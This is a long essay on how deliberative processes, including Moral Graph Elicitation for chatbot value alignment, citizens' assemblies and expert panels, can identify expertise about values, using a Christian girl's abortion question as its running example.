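# Identifying expert values in a deliberative process without defining experts in advance

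## The problem of expertise about values

A group that has to settle a question about values can count everyone's view equally or give extra weight to the people who know most about the matter. This is an old choice in politics, and it has come up again in work on artificial intelligence because companies have to decide how their chatbots should answer people who ask for moral advice. In one such request, a user says she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, showed this request to members of the American public and asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. All three work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, which researches how AI systems and institutions can serve what people value.

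Whose view of a good reply should count for more, if anyone's? A woman who once had an abortion might know something that most people do not, and so might a woman who decided against one, a pastor, a doctor or a moral philosopher. Suppose 20 people in a sample of 500 have been in the girl's position and learned from it what helps and what hurts. In an equal vote they have 4 per cent of the votes, so they will be outvoted unless the other 480 already share their insight. Klingefjord and colleagues make this complaint about voting in general, arguing that the most egalitarian methods pull the result towards average opinion and have no way to incorporate expert knowledge.

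The obvious remedy, giving experts a larger say, requires somebody to decide who the experts are. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the call for proposals that led to the study, offered ten grants of $100,000 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. A footnote suggests that a question involving a minority group may need more participants from that group, and that a question about technology and children may need educators and psychologists. This is sensible, but an organiser must still decide which groups a question affects and which professions understand it before any participant has given a view. For the girl's question, the organiser might list women, Christians, obstetricians or clergy, and that choice would partly determine the answer.

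OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company's review of the ten projects, contains an example of each approach. One team found that every session had a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced outcomes that this group strongly disagreed with. Another team held expert workshops instead. A minority with strong feelings may have seen something that others missed, or it may just feel strongly, and a vote count can't show which.

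### Facts and values

Separating expertise about facts from expertise about values removes some of the difficulty. *Procedural Moral Enhancement* illustrates the difference with an argument: Senator Barney accepts bribes; anyone who accepts bribes should be punished; therefore Senator Barney should be punished. A reliable witness to the bribery can support the first premise, which is factual, but not the second, which is a moral claim.

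The girl's question divides in the same way. A doctor or a lawyer knows more than most people about how far along the pregnancy is, what the law allows where she lives and what the medical risks are, and few would object to relying on them for this. Their expertise doesn't settle how much her faith should weigh against her other plans, or whether a reply should steer her at all. In practice, the two kinds of advice tend to be mixed. Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that positions offered as expert opinion frequently contain elements from outside the expert's field, including values. For example, a doctor who tells the girl that the procedure is safe, and that she therefore has nothing to worry about, goes beyond medical training in drawing that conclusion.

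Could anyone be an expert on the part that remains? *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* defines a moral expert as someone more likely than a non-expert to get moral matters right, and considers two doubts. The first is that there are no moral facts, and so nothing to be an expert about. The paper's reply is that talk of moral expertise doesn't require a full theory of moral facts, only that people can be mistaken in their moral claims and that some such claims are sounder than others. This seems a modest requirement, since anyone who has changed their mind on a moral question and thinks the change was an improvement already accepts it.

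The other doubt, which is harder to dismiss, is that nobody can identify moral experts even if they exist. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* discusses this doubt as it arises in hospitals, where staff and families ask ethics consultants for help. The sceptical argument is that people hold well-justified but different opinions about right and wrong, and no one is in a privileged position to judge between them. Several writers therefore think consultants should mediate rather than tell people what to do. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes a case in which designers simply picked someone. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from a professional ethicist who scored possible responses to each case against four moral duties and said which was right. The program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best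 it approximated the advice of the one who trained it.

### What counts as a value

People give different kinds of answers to the girl's question, and whether the answers can be combined depends a good deal on the kind collected. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) uses the abortion question to distinguish these kinds. A preference is a ranking of options, such as placing a reply that recommends keeping the baby above one that recommends an abortion, or the reverse. The ranking contains no reason, so two people with opposite rankings have nothing to discuss. A slogan such as "pro-choice" or "pro-life" names a side, and it may stand for a carefully considered position or for mere loyalty to a group.

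Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define a value as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. In their example, someone choosing a restaurant in which to catch up with a dear friend needs it to be open, which is only instrumental, but also wants it to allow intimacy, which is a value. On the abortion question, one criterion that participants supplied was whether the reply could help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Another was whether it could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda on her. They pair the first with the rule of following a religious leader and the second with "pro-choice". A single reply could meet both criteria, but no reply could satisfy both of the opposed preferences, and this is the main reason to think that values might be combined when preferences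 conflict.

The definition also excludes a good deal, and some of the agreement it makes possible comes from these exclusions. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the August 2023 post that set out the design, states that "white supremacy" is not a value under the definition; the chatbot looks for a relatable motive behind it, such as protecting one's community. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, concedes that some rules have no underlying value, in which case the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. A participant who believes that abortion is killing might fairly object that this belief is what matters, and that a card about wise mentors does not address it.

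Later work at OpenAI also examines the reasons behind preferences. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria, so a reader can see which response a crowd preferred and why.

Lived experience is knowledge gained by being in a situation oneself. One participant in the 2024 study first answered with a slogan, that the girl would be committing murder. When the interviewing chatbot asked for a personal story, she recalled how scared and worried she had been when she thought she was pregnant at college, and said she would have had an abortion. She said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. A survey that recorded only her first answer would have missed this experience. Her change of mind also suggests that people who have faced the same situation may not draw the same conclusion from it.

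An expert value is a value held by people with relevant knowledge or experience of the situation at hand. Klingefjord and colleagues use relevant life experience as their proxy for expertise. For the abortion question, they looked to women who had considered having an abortion. This proxy is reasonable but loose, because people can understand their own experiences poorly, and a good counsellor may understand an experience well without having had it.

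Deliberative aggregation means combining many people's contributions after they have seen one another's reasons. An ordinary poll on the girl's question would count first opinions. In a deliberative version, someone inclined to tell her to see her pastor might first read why another participant would start by asking what she is afraid of, and then give a judgement. Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging values partly because people live in different circumstances that call for different values, and partly because people learn. Averaging, they write, would mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They assume here that some values are wiser than others and that a crowd can identify them.

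### A process without appointed experts

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is an attempt to identify expertise about values without appointing experts. A chatbot interviews each participant about what a good reply should take into account, then writes a values card, a short statement of one value that lists what a person who holds it pays attention to when choosing. Participants then read transition stories, in which a language model describes someone moving from one value to another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. Where participants broadly agree, the organisers record an edge, a link from the less wise value to the wiser one in a given context. The cards and edges together make up the moral graph. PageRank, an algorithm that scores an item by the scores of the items pointing to it, then ranks the values, and no participant's judgement gets extra weight for qualifications or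 past experience.

The Meaning Alignment Institute ran the trial with one of OpenAI's ten grants, for which nearly 1,000 teams had applied. It recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants, to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions: the girl's, a parent's about a ten-year-old son who sits at his computer and refuses to do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters who stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The people who designed the process also evaluated it, and Lowe was a researcher at OpenAI during most of the work. Both facts are reasons to look closely at how the team measured success, though neither discredits the findings.

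Participants in the trial had to consider only how a chatbot should reply to one frightened person, not whether abortion is wrong or what the law should be. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on values for the reply while still disagreeing about abortion itself.

The study is interesting for the problem of expertise because of the claim, made in its abstract, that expert values often end up ranked highest even though nobody has settled beforehand who the experts are. "Often" is generous, since the supporting test followed one value on one of the three questions. The claim is also narrower than it first sounds, because the researchers needed some definition of experts afterwards to say whose values had risen, even though participants worked without one.

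The Meaning Alignment Institute described the hope behind this claim in a design post before the trial. It wanted wisdom to "percolate up" from wherever it is found in society, without privileging the rich, the prestigious or the well-connected. It said it was unsure this would happen, and gave the example of a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner. Such a doctor may have the best ideas about how to advise patients in difficult situations, and other people who read the doctor's values card would probably see that it was wiser than what they would have done themselves. The example combines several claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

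It is unclear whether experience gives insight. A doctor who has spent years with frightened patients may have learned what such people need, or may only have formed habits that suit one clinic. A woman who has had an abortion knows her own case closely, but that doesn't establish that she knows what would help a stranger with a different family and faith.

Other people may not recognise the doctor's insight. If they lack the doctor's knowledge, they may have no clear basis for judging the card. Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants could assess moral reasoning about situations they had never experienced. But a language model had written the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people.

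Even if experienced people do have better judgment about values, and others can recognize this, being right does not by itself give them authority over those who are not persuaded. Someone who thinks abortion is murder still has to live with a chatbot whose advice follows values that other people judged wiser. The design post called the legitimacy of the approach uncertain because it departs from "one person, one vote", and advised against using the process for disputes in which one group must win and another lose. Klingefjord and colleagues treat the girl's question as one that a wise enough reply can answer to everyone's satisfaction, but a person who believes that the unborn child has a claim of its own may see it as a dispute in which somebody loses.

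## Choosing the experts beforehand

Most public bodies that want expert judgement on a question of values choose their experts before the discussion starts. The four main ways to do this are to rely on credentials, give better-informed people extra votes, appoint witnesses to address the decision-makers, or reserve seats for people the decision will affect.

When a hospital hires an ethics consultant because of a degree, universities have already done most of the selecting. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can judge rival specialists, treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. Established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions they regard as fundamental. The hospital therefore gets the profession's shared outlook along with the consultant's skill. Someone who learned the same things outside the profession,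 such as a woman who has been through an unwanted pregnancy, has no such credential.

In 1861, John Stuart Mill proposed giving better-educated citizens more than one vote. British graduates could elect members of Parliament for their universities as well as vote where they lived, until a 1948 law ended the practice. Legislators decide who gets these extra votes, so people who already hold power choose whose judgement counts for more. The extra votes also apply to every question, so a chemist gets more say on divorce law.

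A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. The organisers pick the witnesses, but only the citizens vote, so witnesses have a milder kind of power and must persuade them. The organisers' choice still matters a good deal, because the citizens can't consider evidence that nobody presents to them.

Reserved seats go to people whom a decision affects, whether or not they have any training. The organiser decides which groups those are, and then somebody has to pick individuals from each group, which is difficult if its members disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Some groups differed on average. Men, for example, rated the replies as 18 per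 cent less toxic than women did. But agreement within each group was fairly low. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. On toxicity it was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 among liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters. Each reply had only about three raters, and scoring a reply is a cruder task than explaining what matters in a situation. Even so, the low agreement suggests that a woman given a reserved seat might not represent the views of other women.

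### The credentials problem

All four methods assume that whoever chooses the experts can recognise one. This is realistic for many subjects, because experts make claims that other people can check later. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone with special knowledge could have made that prediction in 2000, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day can see whether it was right. After enough correct predictions like this, a layperson can infer that the predictor has special knowledge, without learning any astronomy.

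Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, sets out an argument by the philosopher Michael Cholbi that morality has no such test. Cholbi calls the difficulty the credentials problem, and it runs as follows:

1. A moral expert is someone who very reliably, though not infallibly, gives correct moral advice.
2. Such people may exist, and they may be able to recognise one another.
3. An outsider who wants to identify one has to see that the person's advice is sound, or that the reasons behind it are.
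4. Telling sound moral advice and reasons from unsound ones takes moral expertise, which the outsider lacks.
5. Someone who has that expertise doesn't need the advice.
6. So the people who need moral experts can't find them, and the people who can find them don't need them.

Before criticising the argument, Nguyen fills a gap in it. Few people can follow particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Outsiders may therefore be able to judge a field that has no test of its own by using the test of a related field. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has no test that outsiders can interpret and no link to a field that has one. Morality is a likely example, since an immoral person would not recognise a good recommendation as good, and no other field seems to depend on moral results as engineering depends on physics.

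Goldman describes several kinds of evidence that a layperson could use instead of a track record. A listener who can't assess the premises of an argument can still notice that one speaker answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. This is some sign of greater knowledge, though Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker may give the same impression. A listener can also look for interests that might distort a judgement. Goldman cites research on reports about new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Similarly, it would help to know whether a pregnancy counsellor's employer campaigns for or against abortion. But someone with no stake in a question may also lack insight into it.

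The remaining option is to see what other experts think, and here an organiser can easily go wrong by counting heads. Goldman works through the problem with probabilities. Let H be some claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. How far their agreement should move a listener towards H depends on this ratio:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) × P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true)] ÷ [P(X believes H, if H is false) × P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

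If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true, the two terms for Y cancel out, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose X has an 80 per cent chance of believing H if H is true and a 40 per cent chance if H is false. X's belief then doubles the odds in favour of H. Y's agreement doubles them again if Y is equally accurate and reasons independently, but leaves them unchanged if Y merely follows X. Ten ethicists who learned their views from one teacher may therefore provide little more evidence than one of them.

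### Replies to the problem

Nguyen's main reply is that step 5 is false. Cholbi divides people into complete novices and experts who need no help, but most people have some moral competence and some need of advice. Someone who knows that he tends to misjudge what is racially offensive can rely on a friend whose judgement has proved good in other matters. An adviser can also show that her judgement is better than his by repeatedly offering arguments that he comes to see are better than his own. This account fits the Christian girl's question about abortion quite well, because almost everyone who considers it already knows something about fear, family or faith.

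This reply has a problem because people who rely on their own judgement to choose advisers will choose badly if that judgement is bad. In Nguyen's example, a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick an adviser who makes him worse, and he will then pick the next one with even worse judgement.

It also helps individuals more than it helps organisers. A person looking for advice has to satisfy only herself, but an organiser who appoints a panel for everyone needs a method that people on all sides accept. Nguyen calls such a method a "public license" and, building on work by the philosopher Sarah McGrath, argues that morality can't have one. McGrath compares moral vision with eyesight, where a test can show whose vision is poor, and says there is no equivalent test for moral vision. Strong conservatives and strong liberals would appoint different panels, so neither side could use its panel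 to settle anything with the other. The podcast biounethical, on which McGrath was a guest, says she believes moral expertise is no more suspect in principle than other kinds, but that identifying the experts is especially hard.

One could try to supply the missing test by following up the people who took the advice. If an adviser's clients usually find that their lives go better after they follow her advice, and nothing else important has changed, that is some evidence that the advice was good. Seeing that a family has become happier takes only elementary moral sense. The test might work tolerably well for a marriage counsellor, but it works badly for the girl's question because people who disagree about abortion also disagree about whose lives to consider when judging the outcome.

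Hospital ethicists instead point to how much they already agree on. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* gives examples: a patient who has the capacity to decide may refuse all treatment, and someone who decides on a patient's behalf should speak for the patient. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, holds that experts need to know moral theory, but the Harvard ethicists think their competence doesn't depend on settling which theory is correct. Their view seems right for ordinary hospital work. But while agreement about who may refuse treatment can qualify someone to advise on refusals, it doesn't qualify anyone to say how much weight a religious objection to abortion should have.

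### Are philosophers better judges?

In a short 1972 paper, *Moral Experts*, Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have advantages over most people. Their training helps them detect bad arguments, they understand moral concepts, and they can spend their working lives on questions for which other people have little time. He thought someone with these advantages could reasonably expect to reach sound conclusions more often. His case is appealing partly because it doesn't rely on a special moral sense, and an outsider can check whether someone has had the training and the time.

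*Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* objects that philosophers should not want other people to defer to them, for reasons of autonomy and democracy. That objection would hold even if Singer were right about philosophers' abilities. His claim about their abilities is partly empirical, and one part of it is easy to test. If philosophers judge moral cases better than other people, irrelevant features of how a case is presented should presumably affect them less.

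Experimental philosophers had already found such effects in laypeople. Defenders of philosophical intuition replied that we could infer little about trained philosophers from these findings, an argument known as the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes how this reply led researchers to run the same tests on philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed judgements by similar amounts in all three groups.

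Schwitzgebel and Cushman then ran a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, designed to give expertise the best chance of making a difference. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Instead of the Push case, some participants saw a Drop case, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track.

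Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average they gave Switch 3.2 if they saw it first, and 4.2 if they had just read about someone pushing or dropping a person to his death. Twenty-four per cent rated Push and Switch as equally bad when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when Push came first. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Their shifts were slightly smaller in these comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

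Specialising in ethics did not reduce the effect of order either. Among philosophy professors who specialised in it, 26 per cent rated the two cases alike when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The order made more difference to the specialists' ratings, though there were only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

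Wording affected philosophers' judgements in much the same way as other participants'. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this and a similar scenario, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, but 32 per cent did when the same options described how many would be saved. For non-philosophers, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect, to consider other ways of describing the case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long as the others, or longer, but the effects were no smaller.

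One finding from the 2012 study did not replicate. In that study, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed the general principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. 62 per cent endorsed it in one order and 46 per cent in the other. In the later study, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, which is no real difference.

These results count against the idea that a philosophy degree makes someone's verdicts on hard cases steadier. They are weaker evidence against Singer, because steadiness is not the same as being right, and 15 seconds of reflection is not much like the months he had in mind, during which a philosopher can gather facts and test a position against objections. The results also don't support relying on ordinary people instead, since their verdicts shifted just as much. Anyone who shows participants moral cases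 or stories should vary the order and the wording, whoever the participants are.

### The demographic objection

Even if a test did pick out people who know more, giving them more power might make decisions worse. The philosopher David Estlund calls this the demographic objection to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he allows that education may improve people's political judgement. But educated people also differ from everyone else in class, race and background, so they may share blind spots that could do enough harm to cancel the benefit of what they know.

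If nine experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, but share a background and always go wrong on the same questions, their majority vote is also right 80 per cent of the time. If nine people are each right only 65 per cent of the time but make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 83 per cent of the time. The less competent group does slightly better because its members' errors are independent, which is also why Goldman discounts experts who copy one another. Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes, and ordinary people share prejudices too, so the example shows only that picking the best individuals need not produce the best group.

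Defenders of epistocracy can reply that the imbalance should be corrected. An organiser could pass a fixed share of people from each social group, or give more weight to the votes of groups that are underrepresented among those who pass the test. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), goes further and considers using statistics to estimate what the whole public would want if it were fully informed. These proposals deal with biases that someone has already noticed and measured. Estlund answers that the educated may have other damaging features that nobody has identified and that therefore nobody can correct for. Ingham and Wiens (2021) generalise the objection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*.

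If any unknown bias were enough to reject a proposal, equal voting would have to be rejected too, since voters are not a fair sample of the public either. The objection seems most serious when the chosen people have binding power over everyone else, because then no one outside the group can correct a mistake that its members share. Estlund also makes a separate argument about what people could reasonably accept, which concerns legitimacy more than error. Both objections apply less to appointed witnesses, provided that those who listen to them are free to disagree.

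### The Irish Citizens' Assembly

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which sat from October 2016 to April 2018, is a good public test of appointed witnesses. Its first subject was abortion. Since 1983, the Eighth Amendment to the Irish constitution had recognised an equal right to life of the mother and the unborn, which in practice ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. The government asked 99 citizens, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, to consider what should happen to the amendment. A polling company recruited the citizens to match the population by age, sex, social class and region. They spent five weekends on the amendment.

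No member of the Assembly was chosen for expertise or experience. The chair and her staff, helped by academic and professional advisers, arranged for lawyers, doctors and ethicists to speak. The citizens also listened to recorded interviews with six women who had faced the consequences of the amendment. Seventeen organisations made presentations. Two of them could claim lived experience but wanted opposite things: Terminations for Medical Reasons, which represents parents who ended pregnancies after a grave diagnosis, and Women Hurt, whose members regret their abortions.

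In April 2017 the citizens voted by secret ballot. Of those voting, 87 per cent said that the constitution should not keep the amendment in full, and 57 per cent favoured replacing it with a clause that let parliament make the law. 64 per cent wanted that law to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, though they disagreed about how late in pregnancy this should apply. In a referendum in May 2018, 66 per cent of voters supported removing the amendment. The figures are close enough to suggest that the Assembly's views were similar to the public's.

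It is harder to say what the witnesses contributed. The organisers ran no second assembly with different speakers, so no one can know whether six other women would have led to a different result. The referendum went the same way, which shows that the public agreed with the citizens, but both could have reached that view without the experts. The choice of speakers did matter to the people involved. When a parliamentary committee took up the Assembly's report, members who opposed abortion complained that the committee's own list of witnesses favoured repeal. Both sides accepted that the committee should hear experts but disagreed about which ones, as Nguyen's argument about public licences would lead one to expect.

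There is fairly little research on how organisers choose witnesses. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody, Low and colleagues, 2020) examines the choice through citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. Among other things, it discusses the difference between witnesses who inform a jury and witnesses who argue a case. A jury has different reasons to trust an engineer who explains how turbines work and a campaigner who opposes them, and one person may both explain and campaign. The testimony of the six Irish women raises a similar question. Each told the citizens what had happened to her, which she was better placed to know than anyone else. But a listener could easily take her story as an argument about what the law should be, and another woman with a similar story might have disagreed about the law.

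### Expert panels at AI developers

Companies that build chatbots mostly choose their experts by credential. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to change how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, self-harm or emotional dependence on the chatbot. It drew them from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists it had assembled. The clinicians described what good replies would look like and rated the models' replies. Another 262 physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in May 2025.

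When the clinicians in the October report rated the same reply, they agreed between 71 and 77 per cent of the time. This is less agreement than it sounds, because two raters who each approved 70 per cent of replies at random would still agree 58 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably clinical, but some may be about values. Two psychiatrists could agree on a diagnosis and still differ over whether a chatbot should contradict a frightened person or first keep the conversation going. OpenAI chose the clinicians and also decides what to do when they differ, so it has a good deal of influence over a question that medicine does not settle.

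Other projects give appointed experts a smaller part. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the case-law approach of Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang (2023), in which precedents guide a model's decisions, because somebody has to specify the relevant expertise beforehand. The criticism is accurate but could give the impression that experts decide the cases. In the project that Chen and Zhang's group ran with one of OpenAI's ten grants, experts in workshops named the features of a case that matter, such as how urgent a legal problem is. A language model then varied those features to produce new cases, and the plan was for members of the public to judge them.

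Konya, Schirch, Irwin and colleagues (2023) also chose their experts in advance when they tested a process for writing chatbot policies in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. Members of the American public discussed a topic online, GPT-4 turned their points of agreement into a draft, and experts and the public then suggested revisions. The experts could not overrule anyone, and the public had the final vote. Support for the three resulting policies ranged from 75 to 81 per cent.

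### The case for appointing experts

The most familiar advantage of appointing experts is speed. If a company learns that its chatbot is encouraging someone's delusions, it can call a psychiatrist the same day. Speed matters less when the question is less urgent, since Konya and colleagues ran their whole process with more than 1,500 people in about two weeks.

Accountability is a stronger argument for naming experts in advance. People can ask a named expert about her reasons and her sources of income, and they can blame the organiser who appointed her if she proves a bad choice. When a ranking comes from the judgements of several hundred anonymous participants, nobody in particular has to defend it.

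The best argument for choosing experts beforehand, at least for questions like the girl's, is that it can guarantee small groups a hearing. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population has lived through some rare situation. If an organiser draws 99 people at random, as many as sat in the Irish Assembly, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them will have lived through it. With 500 people the chance falls below 1 per cent, but the sample will still include only about five such people on average. Inviting a few of them takes little effort and removes the risk that they will be missing. The organiser doesn't have to give them extra votes or declare them wiser than anyone else, and can let the other participants decide how much weight to give their views.

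## What experience can teach about values

An organiser who invites people with lived experience assumes that they know something about the situation that others don't. The argument behind this assumption runs roughly as follows:

1. People who have been in a situation know things about it that others find hard to learn, such as what it felt like and what helped.
2. Some of that knowledge bears on what matters in the situation.
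3. People who have such knowledge usually take it into account when they form their values.
4. So people who have been in a situation usually hold better-informed values about it than people who haven't.

Step 3 is the weakest. A woman who has faced an unwanted pregnancy may learn a great deal about what someone in that position needs and still judge wrongly. She may also draw a mistaken lesson from the experience, or prefer not to think about it again.

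### Mill's competent judges

Mill gave experienced people a great deal of authority in *Utilitarianism*, which appeared in the same year as his proposal for extra votes. He wanted to show that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and not just larger. His test was to ask people who had known both. He thought they would choose a life that used their higher faculties even if it left them less content. A fool may disagree with Socrates about whose life is better, but the fool knows only one of the two lives. Mill's argument has four steps:

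1. To find out which of two experiences is more worth having, somebody has to compare them.
2. Only people who have had both, and can still appreciate both, are able to do this.
3. No other evidence could overrule their comparison.
4. So their preference settles the matter, or the preference of the majority if they disagree.

Mill defends step 3 by asking how else anyone could decide which of two pains is worse. This argument is persuasive about pain but helps little with abortion, because Mill limits the judges' authority to how worthwhile an experience is "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences". A woman who has ended one pregnancy and continued another can compare what each was like, although she was probably older the second time and may have had a different partner. But she can't learn from that comparison whether a fetus has a right to life.

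Mill also had to explain why some people who know both kinds of pleasure end up with the lower kind. He answered that they have lost the ability to enjoy the higher kind, which he called "a very tender plant", through lack of use. This often happens, for example when people are too tired to read after work. But the explanation also lets Mill dismiss any judge who prefers the lower pleasure. People who argue about abortion do much the same when they say that a woman who regrets hers has been manipulated, or that a woman who doesn't is in denial.

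### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume argues that judging art well takes more than experience. His true judges have good sense, delicate feeling, long practice, a wide range of comparisons and no prejudice, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

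Hume then asks how anyone can tell such judges from pretenders. He admits that the question is embarrassing, but answers that it is one of fact. People can argue about whether a critic has good sense and is free from prejudice, as they argue about other facts, and they agree that these qualities are worth having. Hume is more hopeful here than Cholbi, who thinks that people without moral expertise can't recognise it in others. According to Hume, many people have only a faint sense of beauty when left to themselves but can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out, and each person who comes to admire a real poet wins over others. Moral Graph Elicitation relies on participants to recognise a wiser value in much the same way.

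Hume's process takes a long time, however. He allows that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a while, and his evidence for Homer's greatness is that readers still admired him after two thousand years. A single 15-minute session can't distinguish lasting approval from a fashion. Values also lack the kind of proof found in Hume's wine story, where emptying the barrel revealed a key that showed the two men were right. Hume says their taste would have been just as good if nobody had found the key, but harder to prove.

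He also warns that words can make people seem to agree when they don't. Everyone praises elegance in writing and condemns bombast, because the words themselves imply praise and blame, but critics disagree when they discuss particular books. He thinks that some of the apparent agreement about morals has the same source. Nearly everyone would endorse a card that recommended compassion towards the pregnant girl, including people who would give her opposite advice. Agreement on a card therefore means little unless the card describes what a compassionate person would attend to.

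Hume doesn't treat morality simply as a branch of taste. He can overlook strange customs in an old poem, but not cruelty that the poet seems to admire. He thinks someone who is sure of a moral standard is right not to set it aside to please a writer.

### Experiences that people can't value beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a more recent reason to think that experience matters. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, a modern one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would gain immortality and great strength, but you would be undead, and you can't know what this would be like until it is too late to change your mind. Paul thinks some ordinary decisions are similar, such as whether to have a child. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like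 only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about or how she sees herself.

*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* reconstructs Paul's reasoning around a Knowledge Premise, which is step 3 below:

1. The standard way to choose rationally is to judge how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, and then pick the option with the highest expected value.
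2. How good an outcome would be for someone depends partly on what it would be like for her.
3. For some experiences, a person can know what they are like only if she has had them.
4. So she can't judge the value of those outcomes beforehand, and can't choose in the standard way.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing exactly what it is like. One of their methods is to compare it with similar experiences she has already had, from which she can learn enough to judge how likely she is to welcome the new one. Someone who has never been pregnant, for example, may have been ill for months or looked after a small child. The reply seems right about decisions, since a rough estimate is enough to choose sensibly. But people who have had the experience don't need to rely on resemblance, so they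 may still know more than those who are estimating.

Woollard, in *Mother Knows Best*, applies Paul's idea to pregnancy and the ethics of abortion. She distinguishes having information from grasping what it means. Someone may know that pregnant women often feel sick without grasping what months of sickness are like. While pregnant, Woollard wrote in 20-minute intervals between bouts of vomiting. Her eyesight changed, and the bones in her feet spread so that her shoes no longer fitted. She thinks good memoirs help other people grasp some of this but can't convey all of it, because there are too many details and they alter one another, and because growing another person inside one's body is unlike anything else.

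Women's pregnancies also differ. Woollard suggests thinking of them as points in a space, where similar pregnancies are close together. A woman knows her own pregnancy well, can easily understand those near it, and may not understand distant ones at all. Someone who has had chemotherapy may understand extreme pregnancy sickness better than a mother who was only slightly ill. A senior midwife who has never been pregnant knows the range of pregnancies well, but not what any of them feels like. Woollard concludes that being pregnant doesn't automatically teach a woman what pregnancy is like in general. She has to work out how her own case relates to others.

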